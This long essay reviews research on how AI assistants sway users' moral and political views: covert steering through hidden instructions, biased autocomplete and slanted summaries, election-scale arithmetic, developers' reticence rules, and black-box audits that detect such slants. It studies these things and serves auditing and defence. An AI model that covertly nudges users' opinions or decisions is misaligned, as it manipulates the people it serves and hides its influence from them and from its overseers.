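For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in December 2022, two weeks after its release, and got contradictory answers when they varied the wording. They kept three answers for the sacrifice and three against, and showed one to each of 1,851 US residents. Each participant then judged one of two trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing a large stranger into its path. The researchers told half the participants that the answer came from a moral adviser and did not mention ChatGPT.

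The advice changed people's judgments in both problems, and knowing that it came from a chatbot made little difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have judged the same way without it, but only 67% thought the other participants would have. The judgments people said they would have made without the advice still followed whichever advice they had read, which suggests that they could not discount its influence.

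The analysis covers only the 767 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. The researchers planned this restriction in advance, but it selects people who paid attention, so the average effect on everyone who saw the advice was probably smaller. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a follow-up with 1,925 people, found that ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's, though it did not affect some decisions, particularly those driven by negative emotions.

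Later experiments used real conversations. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and a utilitarian one that reasoned from what would produce the most overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. In half the dilemmas, breaking a rule against harm led to a better overall outcome. In the other half it did not, so both kinds of reasoning rejected the harm. Comparing the two halves let the researchers measure rule-based and utilitarian leanings separately.

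Each chatbot strengthened people's leaning toward the moral view it was built to express. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The rule-based gap had shrunk by about two-fifths, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered their answers. They had exchanged an average of 49 messages with the chatbot, far more moral discussion than most users have in a sitting.

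In a second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed policies. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based leaning, which lowered their agreement with a policy of abortion freedom by 0.52 points on the rating scale. The chatbot also lowered support for gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination and harsher interrogation of terrorists, so it reduced support for new policies in general rather than favouring one party. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy. These are indirect effects, which combine the chatbot's effect on a person's leaning with the link between that leaning and policy views. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, but they could not assign the leanings, and something else, such as religion, might explain why people with a strong rule-based leaning oppose abortion. The estimate is therefore weaker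 evidence than a direct comparison of the groups' support for the policy would be.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to testing hidden influence. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed them with a chatbot, unaware that it had instructions to change some of their ratings. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people with acts whose ratings it tried to raise, the average for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7.

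The chatbot always tried to lower ratings above five and raise those below five. Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time anyway, because chance contributes to some of them. The comparison condition might not have revealed this, because its ratings averaged 5.4 and movements towards the middle from high and low ratings could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but a chatbot that tried to raise some high ratings would test it better. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The researchers infer from this that people did not notice the influence, but the evidence is indirect.

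Other evidence suggests that the effect of a single piece of advice fades. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, found that a robot's advice temporarily shifted people's choices, but that people often moved back towards their first preference after hearing different advice. An assistant's users also get advice from friends, newspapers and sometimes rival assistants.

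### When the assistant helps to write

Most of these chatbots argued for a position, so the experiments show that people's moral judgments can be changed, but not that framing alone changes them. Research on writing aids examines something closer to moral nudging.

Much of this work is modelled on an autocomplete experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, which had a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good or why it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely to argue that social media is good as those who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences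 without accepting any suggested text, so the suggestions did not simply replace their own writing.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, much less than the writing did. Few people noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, found its suggestions unbalanced. The researchers chose a strongly one-sided assistant to find out what was possible, so an ordinary one would presumably have less effect.

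A follow-up study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University used more divisive subjects. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing. Biased autocomplete suggestions moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the same arguments in a list did. The roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words also shifted. A second experiment with 1,097 people covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had measured opinions weeks earlier, so they could track each person's shift towards the assistant's side. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce the effect.

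Warnings seem to work better when a chatbot argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, some after reading that its training data favoured the opposing party. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was biased. The difference between open argument and writing help may arise because people can discount an opponent's argument more easily than a sentence they have just written themselves. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may infer their opinions from their own writing or adjust their opinions to match it, but her experiments were not designed to establish the cause.

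Interviews offer some support for this. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had used a biased assistant and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions often appeared before the writers had worked out their own ideas, so the writers spent their time judging the assistant's ideas and building on those they liked. They felt in full control because they could delete anything. In records of 1,291 sessions, topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text people had accepted directly.

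### Why an assistant might owe more reticence than a friend

People generally accept that a friend may volunteer moral opinions. The argument that an assistant should be more reticent starts from the number of people it reaches, and Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. A friend who thinks everyone should forgive their parents can press this view on a few dozen people, while a developer can put it into drafts the assistant writes for millions. Reach alone doesn't establish how much this would change opinion across a population.

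The second premise is that an assistant pushes everyone in the same direction. A model has one set of weights, so its leanings could recur in every conversation, whereas a million friends give conflicting advice and much of its effect cancels out. There is some evidence that models from different companies also push in the same direction. Röttger and colleagues found that drafts from Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek changed how readers saw the writers in nearly the same ways, and no two models had significant effects in opposite directions. But one of those changes was to make people's opinions seem more extreme, whatever those opinions were, which would push the two sides of a debate apart rather than move everyone towards one side.

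Models' moral verdicts are also unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the verdicts of four models were highly sensitive to the story's point of view and even more sensitive to the question's format. Krügel and colleagues regard ChatGPT's contradictory answers as a failing in a moral adviser, but inconsistency also limits steering, because opposing answers largely cancel out across users. Suppose each answer moves a user by the same small amount, and a share *p* of answers favours one side while the rest favour the other. The average push is then 2*p* − 1 times that of a perfectly consistent assistant. At 55% it is a tenth as strong, and at 90% four-fifths as strong. The second premise is therefore a matter of degree, and it becomes truer as developers make their models more consistent.

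Third, users can't see the pattern. Someone who knows a friend is vegetarian can allow for that when she talks about meat, but an assistant's user sees one conversation and has nothing to compare it with. Outsiders also may not know when a company has changed the assistant's tone. *Playing with the dials of belief* considers a setting that makes assistants more soothing in political conversations. Such a setting might mute anger about policing more than anger about taxes, even if the company meant to treat every subject alike.

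These premises show that an assistant might have an unusual kind of influence, but not that using it would be wrong. That conclusion also requires the premise that people should reach their moral views largely through their own reasoning, or that a few companies should not have this much influence over those views even when the companies are right. Someone who thinks a push towards kindness is good wherever it comes from will reject both premises, but must then trust whoever decides what counts as kindness, and whoever takes over that role later.

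### What the developers have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI accept much of this argument in their published rules. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to adopt "norms of professional reticence" about sharing its personal opinions (quoted by Szczesny). Anthropic also wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair and trustworthy (quoted by learntechmaury in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*). It notes that Claude's influence on society differs "in many ways" from any human's, and treats this as a reason for greater honesty (quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Anthropic still wants Claude to have values, and in the January 2026 edition compares it to a person who has good personal values and is also extremely good at their job.

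OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Under a later version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help users make their own decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that if its models chose whom to obey based on the company's own view of the social good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

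These rules cover some kinds of nudge better than others. A rule about sharing opinions applies clearly to an unrequested moral remark, but less clearly to the order of a list or the default wording of a letter, where the model never states an opinion. OpenAI's rule against steering is broader, but most of the Model Spec consists of defaults that operators and users can change. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules. An operator may therefore be able to build an assistant that argues for one side, for example for a church or a campaign group, though another rule forbids helping with "targeted manipulation of political views". Users may not know about the bias unless the operator tells them.

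Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* gives another reason for publishing such rules: people can then tell intended behaviour from unintended. If Claude kept adding moral remarks to recipes, an investigator could use the constitution as evidence that Anthropic had not openly intended this, though it would not show whether the cause was an accident or a secret instruction.

### Objections to reticence

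Any assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to present, as Bhat and colleagues point out. But some choices push users harder than others, so an assistant can still be more or less reticent even if no framing is neutral. It can also make some pushes cancel out. For example, it could vary the order in which it lists considerations, so that half of the users asking about care homes read about duty first and half read about their own health first. Each user would still get a small push, but users as a whole wouldn't be pushed either way. The assistant would still have to choose which considerations to list.

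Reticence may also favour prevailing opinion. An assistant in 1800 that avoided moral remarks would have helped a plantation owner with his accounts without mentioning slavery. If it presented both sides only on questions that people then considered open, reformers would have struggled to get theirs included. This is a strong objection, and it means that a developer cannot call reticence neutral. But it doesn't follow that assistants should volunteer their makers' moral views. A more outspoken assistant in 1800 would probably have learnt its morals from the society around it, and might have defended slavery to everybody. A better remedy is to make minority arguments easy for users to find in their strongest form.

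Finally, some moral claims deserve plain assertion. Krügel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should decline questions that require a moral stance and ideally give arguments on both sides. That would be absurd if someone asked whether torturing a dog for fun is acceptable. OpenAI seems to agree, since, according to techyes, its Model Spec also has models maintain clear moral stances on some issues. But somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and that is itself a moral decision that affects every user. Publishing the decision at least lets people dispute it.

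The objections narrow the case for reticence. An assistant can answer a moral question directly, and users may find it easier to discount an opinion stated openly than one built into a draft. Moral pressure that the user didn't request and can't see is harder to justify.

### Meat, a eulogy and an abortion bill

If someone asks whether to stop eating meat, he wants moral advice. A good answer can state that industrial farming causes animals a great deal of suffering, since this is a matter of evidence, and let him decide how to weigh that against taste, cost, health and custom. If he asks for a roast lamb recipe, a line about the lamb's welfare is a nudge. All three premises apply, because the same line could appear in millions of recipes and each cook would see it once. Leaving it out also has a drawback, since an assistant that never mentions animal welfare in a recipe helps keep meat-eating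 unquestioned. The argument for leaving it out is that he asked how to cook and can raise the moral question whenever he likes. An assistant that adds such remarks should at least not exclude ones its developer disagrees with.

A eulogy for an estranged father is harder, because the assistant has to say something about him. Suppose a woman mentions that she and her father hadn't spoken for 11 years, and the assistant writes, "He wasn't an easy man, but he loved us in his own way." She never said he loved her. The sentence suggests that a daughter should forgive her father, or at least appear to, and she might read it out because it sounds like what people say at funerals.

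In the tests by Röttger and colleagues, AI help made writers seem 9.6 points more optimistic on a 100-point scale and 3.7 points less angry. The distortions were smaller but persisted when the model had the writer's full paragraph. Those tests used political paragraphs, and eulogies are usually kind whoever writes them, so a warm draft doesn't prove that the assistant nudged her. But a general rule against volunteering opinions would not catch this kind of nudge. The assistant could ask her what she wants to say about the 11 years, or offer one draft that mentions them plainly and another that leaves them out.

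The case for reticence is strongest for the abortion bill. Suppose it bans abortion after 15 weeks except in a medical emergency, and a voter asks for a summary. The assistant can tell her what the bill would do without taking a side. If the bill refers to an "unborn child" and the assistant adopts the phrase as its own, it accepts one side's view of what is at stake. If it replaces the phrase with "fetus" without saying so, it hides a choice the drafters made. It can quote the bill's term once and otherwise refer to abortions and weeks of pregnancy.

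Choosing which facts to include is harder, as it is with the slanted answers about people. Mentioning that the bill has no exception for rape makes it sound harsher, but omitting this hides something many voters would want to know. A workable rule is to report every change the bill makes to existing law, including any exception it removes. The assistant should apply the same rule to a bill that extends the limit to 24 weeks, and report any safeguards that bill removes.

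## Whether small pushes add up to real influence

A slant mild enough to escape notice will rarely change anyone's mind in a single answer. But an assistant gives millions of answers, and some kinds of influence that are too small to see in one conversation become powerful across all of them. This is much less true of other kinds.

### Flaws, opinions and decisions

Flaws in code hardly need to add up, because a single flaw that the beneficiary manages to exploit may be enough. More programs give him more chances. In the earlier worked example, 80 planted flaws gave an 87% chance of at least one usable opening, although nearly all of the flaws came to nothing.

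The influence of many small pushes depends on their net effect across the population. Pushes in opposite directions cancel out, so a consistent tilt has much more influence than random error. Suppose an assistant with a million users changes the vote of one in every 100, or 10,000 people. If it moves them at random, one candidate's gains will typically exceed the other's by only about 100 votes. If it moves them all the same way, one candidate gains 10,000 votes.

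A slanted profile matters when it changes a particular decision, such as whom a company hires or how a council votes on a licence. Most decisions are not close enough for a small push to change them. Suppose an employer scores two finalists out of 100. Either is equally likely to be ahead, and the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points. If a slanted summary lowers one finalist's score by a point, she loses the job because of it only if she was ahead by less than a point, which happens in one case in 40. Over 1,000 such appointments, about 25 people lose a job this way, and nobody can tell which 25. Each loses the whole job, even though a one-point change in scores would look trivial in a survey. Decisions also vary far more in importance than opinions do, so one decision in the beneficiary's favour may matter more to him than all the rest.

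### Reach and exposure

For opinion, the total can be written as a product:

influence = reach × exposure × effect per person × share that lasts

Reach is the number of people who use the slanted assistant. Exposure is the share of them whose conversations include the topic. The effect is the average change in those people's views, and the last term is the share of that change that remains when they vote. Because the terms are multiplied together, a very low value for any of them makes the total small, however high the others are. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) similarly insist on counting both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it.

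In surveys cited by Princeton CITP, the share of US adults who have used AI for election information ranges from 8% (Pew Research) to 40% (National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center), depending on how the question is asked. Both figures may leave out people who read AI summaries in search engines, which 65% of Americans report seeing at least sometimes.

The main difficulty for campaigns that use chatbots is getting people to talk to them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million text messages before the 2026 midterms and got over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 messages. An assistant's developer doesn't have this problem, since users come to the assistant with questions. But a political topic still has to come up, and an assistant has few chances to influence the vote of someone who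 uses it only for recipes and spreadsheets.

When politics comes up, users rarely argue. Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* describes a Rutgers University study of 3.9 million conversations from about 74,000 people in the United States. These users objected to an answer in 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for supporting evidence in 0.22%. These figures don't show how often users believed the answers, because someone who doubts an answer can close the window without replying.

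### What open persuasion can do

Chatbots that argue openly can clearly change people's views in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved them by 15.9 points.

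In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could shift voters' choice of candidate. Talking for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved by just over two points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

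A shift on such a scale may not change a vote, since someone can feel a little warmer towards a candidate and still vote against her. But Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that some people did change the vote they said they would cast, about one in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland. David Rand, one of the senior authors, cautioned that voting intentions are not actual votes.

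Newer models are more persuasive still. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

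A hidden slant can't make full use of an AI's ability to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. In the 2026 study, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It was still persuasive, since those debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points. But an assistant that makes one-sided arguments in reply after reply would largely reveal its slant.

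### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of a hidden push. The researchers published their plan beforehand and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it had been told to. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

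A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks moved users' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. One openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

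The sample size gives a rough idea of how precise these figures are. With equal groups of about 1,053 people, and no adjustment for their earlier opinions, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be

√(2/1,053) ≈ 0.044 standard deviations

The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.05 to 0.12 for covert arguing and from 0.27 to 0.45 for the open conversation. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow both intervals, but even if it halved their width, the covert interval would run from just below zero to about 0.08. On this estimate, the covert effect could be zero or more than twice the measured value, but it is very unlikely to be close to the effect of an open conversation.

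The 1-point result already accounts for how often the topic came up, because it averages over everyone in the group, including people who seldom or never raised it. If only one user in five discussed the topic, an average of 1 point would mean 5 points among those users. A policy that dominated the news would come up more often, but people might also hold firmer views on it.

The experiment also differed from what a beneficiary would do, because the chatbot opposed each user's own view. It pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, which would roughly cancel out in an evenly divided population. A beneficiary would push everybody the same way, including people with no opinion, who may be easier to move. The researchers tested only one economic policy, so the result may not apply to an unfamiliar candidate. They also didn't test slanted profiles or drafts written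 in the user's name. The writing-assistant experiments suggest that drafts can have larger effects, at least when everybody has to write about the topic.

An assistant's ordinary slant may do even less than covert arguing. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared conversations with models that answered as usual to conversations with models told to argue for a side. The models told to argue had a large and statistically significant effect on people's answers. The models that answered as usual had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded even the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter.

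### Why other hidden tilts had more effect

Other covert slants have had larger effects than the one in the eight-week experiment, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why that effect was small. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot without telling them that it might have liberal or conservative instructions. In one task, participants asked it about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Four in five began by asking what the subject was. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats' odds of moving further in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high with a conservative chatbot as with a neutral one.

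In the other task, the same participants played a city mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot, and then made a final allocation. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Recognising the bias didn't reduce its effect, although people who reported knowing more about AI were slightly less affected.

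One result shows how hard it is to find a neutral starting point. On topics that liberals usually support, the supposedly neutral chatbot moved people in both parties toward the liberal position, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further.

An experiment published in the journal *PNAS* in 2026 found something similar in decisions about money and personal life. Farahani, writing for the Young Journalists Club, reports that it involved 233 people and that biased advice raised the likelihood of a poor choice by up to 38%. Participants still rated the assistant as helpful. An earlier version, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), reports that people with a manipulative assistant rated the option it was secretly promoting 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than people with a neutral assistant did. These differences are 10 to 20 times the covert effect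 in the eight-week experiment.

Exposure probably explains much of the difference. Fisher's participants had to send the chatbot at least three messages about the subject, and in both experiments people reconsidered a decision just after discussing it, with little time to hear from anyone else. In the eight-week experiment, people went about their lives and encountered the slant only when the policy came up. The topics also mattered, because few people have a settled view on covenant marriage. A hidden slant should therefore have more effect on a one-off decision about something unfamiliar, such as a local ballot measure or a job applicant, than on a long-standing opinion.

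Advice can also change what people do without changing what they believe, so a study that measures only opinions can miss most of its influence. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economics and their explanations for inflation stayed largely the same.

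### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Rand gave Vanguard similar figures of about half in Britain and a third in the United States. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations could make people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but finds no sign that they made anyone more confident. Lower confidence might suit a beneficiary who wants his opponent's supporters to stay at home.

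An assistant can repeat a push every week, which partly makes up for fading. Suppose 40% of an effect remains after four weeks and it fades at a constant rate. About 80% then survives from one week to the next. If every week brings an equal new push, the total levels off at

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4^¼) ≈ 4.9

times the effect of a single week. After eight weekly pushes it has already reached 84% of that limit. On these assumptions, the eight-week experiment lasted long enough to capture most of what the same covert chatbot would achieve in a year. The weak point is the constant rate. If people forget most of a push quickly but keep a small part of it for good, that part could go on accumulating for years, and no experiment has lasted long enough to find out.

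### A sum for 100 million voters

Take an electorate of 100 million and a 1-point shift among those who consult AI about elections:

100,000,000 × 8% × 1% = 80,000

100,000,000 × 40% × 1% = 400,000

The calculation has no separate terms for exposure and fading because the 1-point result already reflects eight weeks of both. It assumes that all these people use assistants with the same tilt. It also counts a changed opinion on one economic policy as a changed vote, which overstates the influence, because many people vote for their party despite disagreeing with some of its policies. The true effect could also be zero rather than 1 point, which would make the total zero. But the total could instead be too low, because the experiment did not single out people who consult AI about elections, and they may be more exposed than its average participant.

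The result is between 0.08% and 0.4% of the electorate. If all of these people switch from one candidate to the other, the gap changes by twice as much, 0.16 to 0.8 percentage points, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one with each switch. A shift this size could decide an election only if it would otherwise have been at least that close.

Some elections are close enough for a small tilt to change the result. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. The same calculation for six million voters gives 4,800 to 24,000 people. But nobody could have known in advance that Florida would be so close. A small tilt is therefore a poor way to win a particular election, and more useful to someone who can leave it in place for many elections and benefit when one is close. It would not have changed the overall result of the 2026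 midterms, which the Democrats won in a landslide, though it could have mattered in a tight individual race.

### Reasons to expect less

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion outside experiments and found almost none. Tadepalli notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes China-linked accounts on X that got most of their attention from within their own circles.

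This is good evidence that cheap AI content doesn't win elections by itself. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because voters choose to ask an assistant but can scroll past an advertisement or an unknown account. Election results also couldn't reveal a tilt as small as the one in the sum, because nobody can detect a shift of less than one point when polls are wrong by four.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that suggests a useful but not revolutionary saving: a chatbot campaign costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

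The estimate doesn't apply to a company whose assistant people already use. If every conversation Vector started had been as persuasive as the open one in the eight-week experiment, which had a 21-point effect, then 1.2 conversations per 100 messages would give about 0.25 points per message sent. The covert chatbot had an effect of about 1 point per user, although over eight weeks and with considerable uncertainty. Covert arguing is far weaker per conversation, but a developer may still get more from it than a campaign gets from texting strangers, because the developer already has an audience.

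Rival assistants should also limit the effect. In the test of voting recommendations, GPT-6.1 Sol favoured Democrats and Grok 4.7 favoured Republicans. If 70% of users have an assistant that leans one way and 30% have one that leans equally far the other way, the net effect is 40% of what it would be if everyone used the first. But this works only if the assistants draw on different sources. The Washington Post tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, a site made with AI and controlled by one man, Ben Torres Ezrick. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude started with voter guides run by nonprofits but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. A user who compared two assistants' answers might therefore have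 been relying on the same site for both. These citation rates don't measure how much the site changed the answers, since an assistant can cite a page just for a polling date.

People who use an assistant also hear from family, colleagues and the news. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026) explains that sociologists since the 1950s have found that the media have only limited influence on opinion. In the account that goes back to Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, people mostly adjust their views to those of their social groups, and the media reach them indirectly, through opinion leaders who follow the news and discuss it with others. This is a reason to doubt that an assistant can move a whole electorate. But an assistant could also affect people who never use it, if the people they listen to use it.

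### Officials and analysts

The strongest reply to these objections is that an assistant could influence a few powerful users rather than the public. One decision by a minister's adviser, a procurement officer or an intelligence analyst may make more difference than thousands of voters do. Exposure is less of an obstacle because their work requires them to ask about the people, companies and policies that the slant's beneficiary cares about. Fading matters less when they decide the same afternoon, and a contract they sign remains in force after the assistant's influence on them has worn off. Influencing only these users also takes far fewer slanted answers than influencing the public, so outsiders have less to find.

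Rival assistants offer little protection if a whole office uses the same one. Suppose five analysts separately assess a supplier, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If their mistakes are independent, at least three of the five will miss it in just under 1% of cases. If they all rely on one assistant that omits the problem 10% of the time, and none checks elsewhere, all five will miss it in 10% of cases. Their agreement will look like confirmation to anyone who reads the reports. Real offices fall between these two cases, since analysts have their own sources and some will check.

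The closest experiment is Fisher's budget task, in which nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on how to divide the money. But they were members of the public playing a mayor, they had nothing at stake, and they used an old model, GPT-3.5. A real mayor has a finance department, last year's budget and councillors who will object if she moves 6% of the money from education to veterans. Experience may also make her harder to persuade. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 among those who knew more.

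Officials are probably most vulnerable to slanted answers on questions that are new to them and that none of their colleagues are following, such as the background of a minor contractor or the record of a candidate for a junior post. A slanted summary may be all that anyone reads before deciding. Each decision is minor, but the same assistant may be writing summaries for hundreds of them, and the people it keeps out of junior posts will not be candidates when senior posts open up.

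## Detecting manipulation by testing answers

Most people who suspect an assistant of manipulation can only send it questions and read the replies, which researchers call black-box testing. A newspaper, a rival company or an opposition party can do this without the developer's permission. With enough replies, a tester can show that an assistant treats two groups differently, estimate the size of the difference and identify a detail that triggers it. But the tester can't tell from the replies who caused the difference or whether anyone intended it.

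Testing answers also can't show that an assistant is free of manipulation. If a tester sends *n* questions and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of manipulated answers could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean answers, one answer in 1,000 could still be manipulated, and that limit applies only to the kinds of question the tester asked.

### The matched-prompt test

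Suppose a tester suspects that a coding assistant writes weaker code for Uyghur groups. She chooses perhaps 100 tasks, such as a sign-in page for an association's website. Before sending any of them, she settles their exact wording and writes down which flaws will count, how many answers she will collect and which comparison will test her suspicion. Otherwise she could stop collecting answers when the results suit her, or report whichever comparison looks worst.

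She then makes the association Uyghur in one version of each request and Welsh in another, and keeps everything else the same, including the system prompt, the settings and the model version. Booz Allen's longer prompts differed in more than one detail, because the American version also asked for better security.

Since harmless changes to a prompt can also alter the code, she adds neutral controls: requests that mention a Basque association, a Maori association, a chess club, or no group. If the flaw rates for these range from 17% to 24%, a rate of 25% for the Uyghur association is little evidence of manipulation.

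She sends each version many times, because an assistant's answers to the same question vary. In Princeton CITP's audit of ChatGPT's memory, answers to questions about local election news differed in slant by at least a point in 38% of comparisons between memory on and memory off, and in 24% of comparisons between answers with the same memory setting. She should also send the versions in random order over the same days, so that an update to the assistant affects them all equally.

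Next, she removes the groups' names from the programs, shuffles the programs and gives them to a grader who doesn't know which request produced which one. Hiding the group is harder with profiles of politicians, because their records identify them. Finally, if she compares several groups, she applies the Bonferroni correction.

### How many answers a test needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers for each version of the prompt:

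n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here *p* is the base rate, or how often the flaw occurs anyway, and *d* is the difference the tester wants to detect. If *d* is large, a value halfway between the two rates works better for *p*. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* at the 5% significance threshold. For that, *d* must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 to raise the chance of detection to 80%. The standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n), and solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16.

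For a rise from 19% to 27.2%, the gap CrowdStrike reported for a Tibetan control system, the halfway value is 23.1%:

16 × 0.231 × 0.769/0.082² ≈ 420

CrowdStrike collected 250 answers per configuration, which gave it about a 59% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

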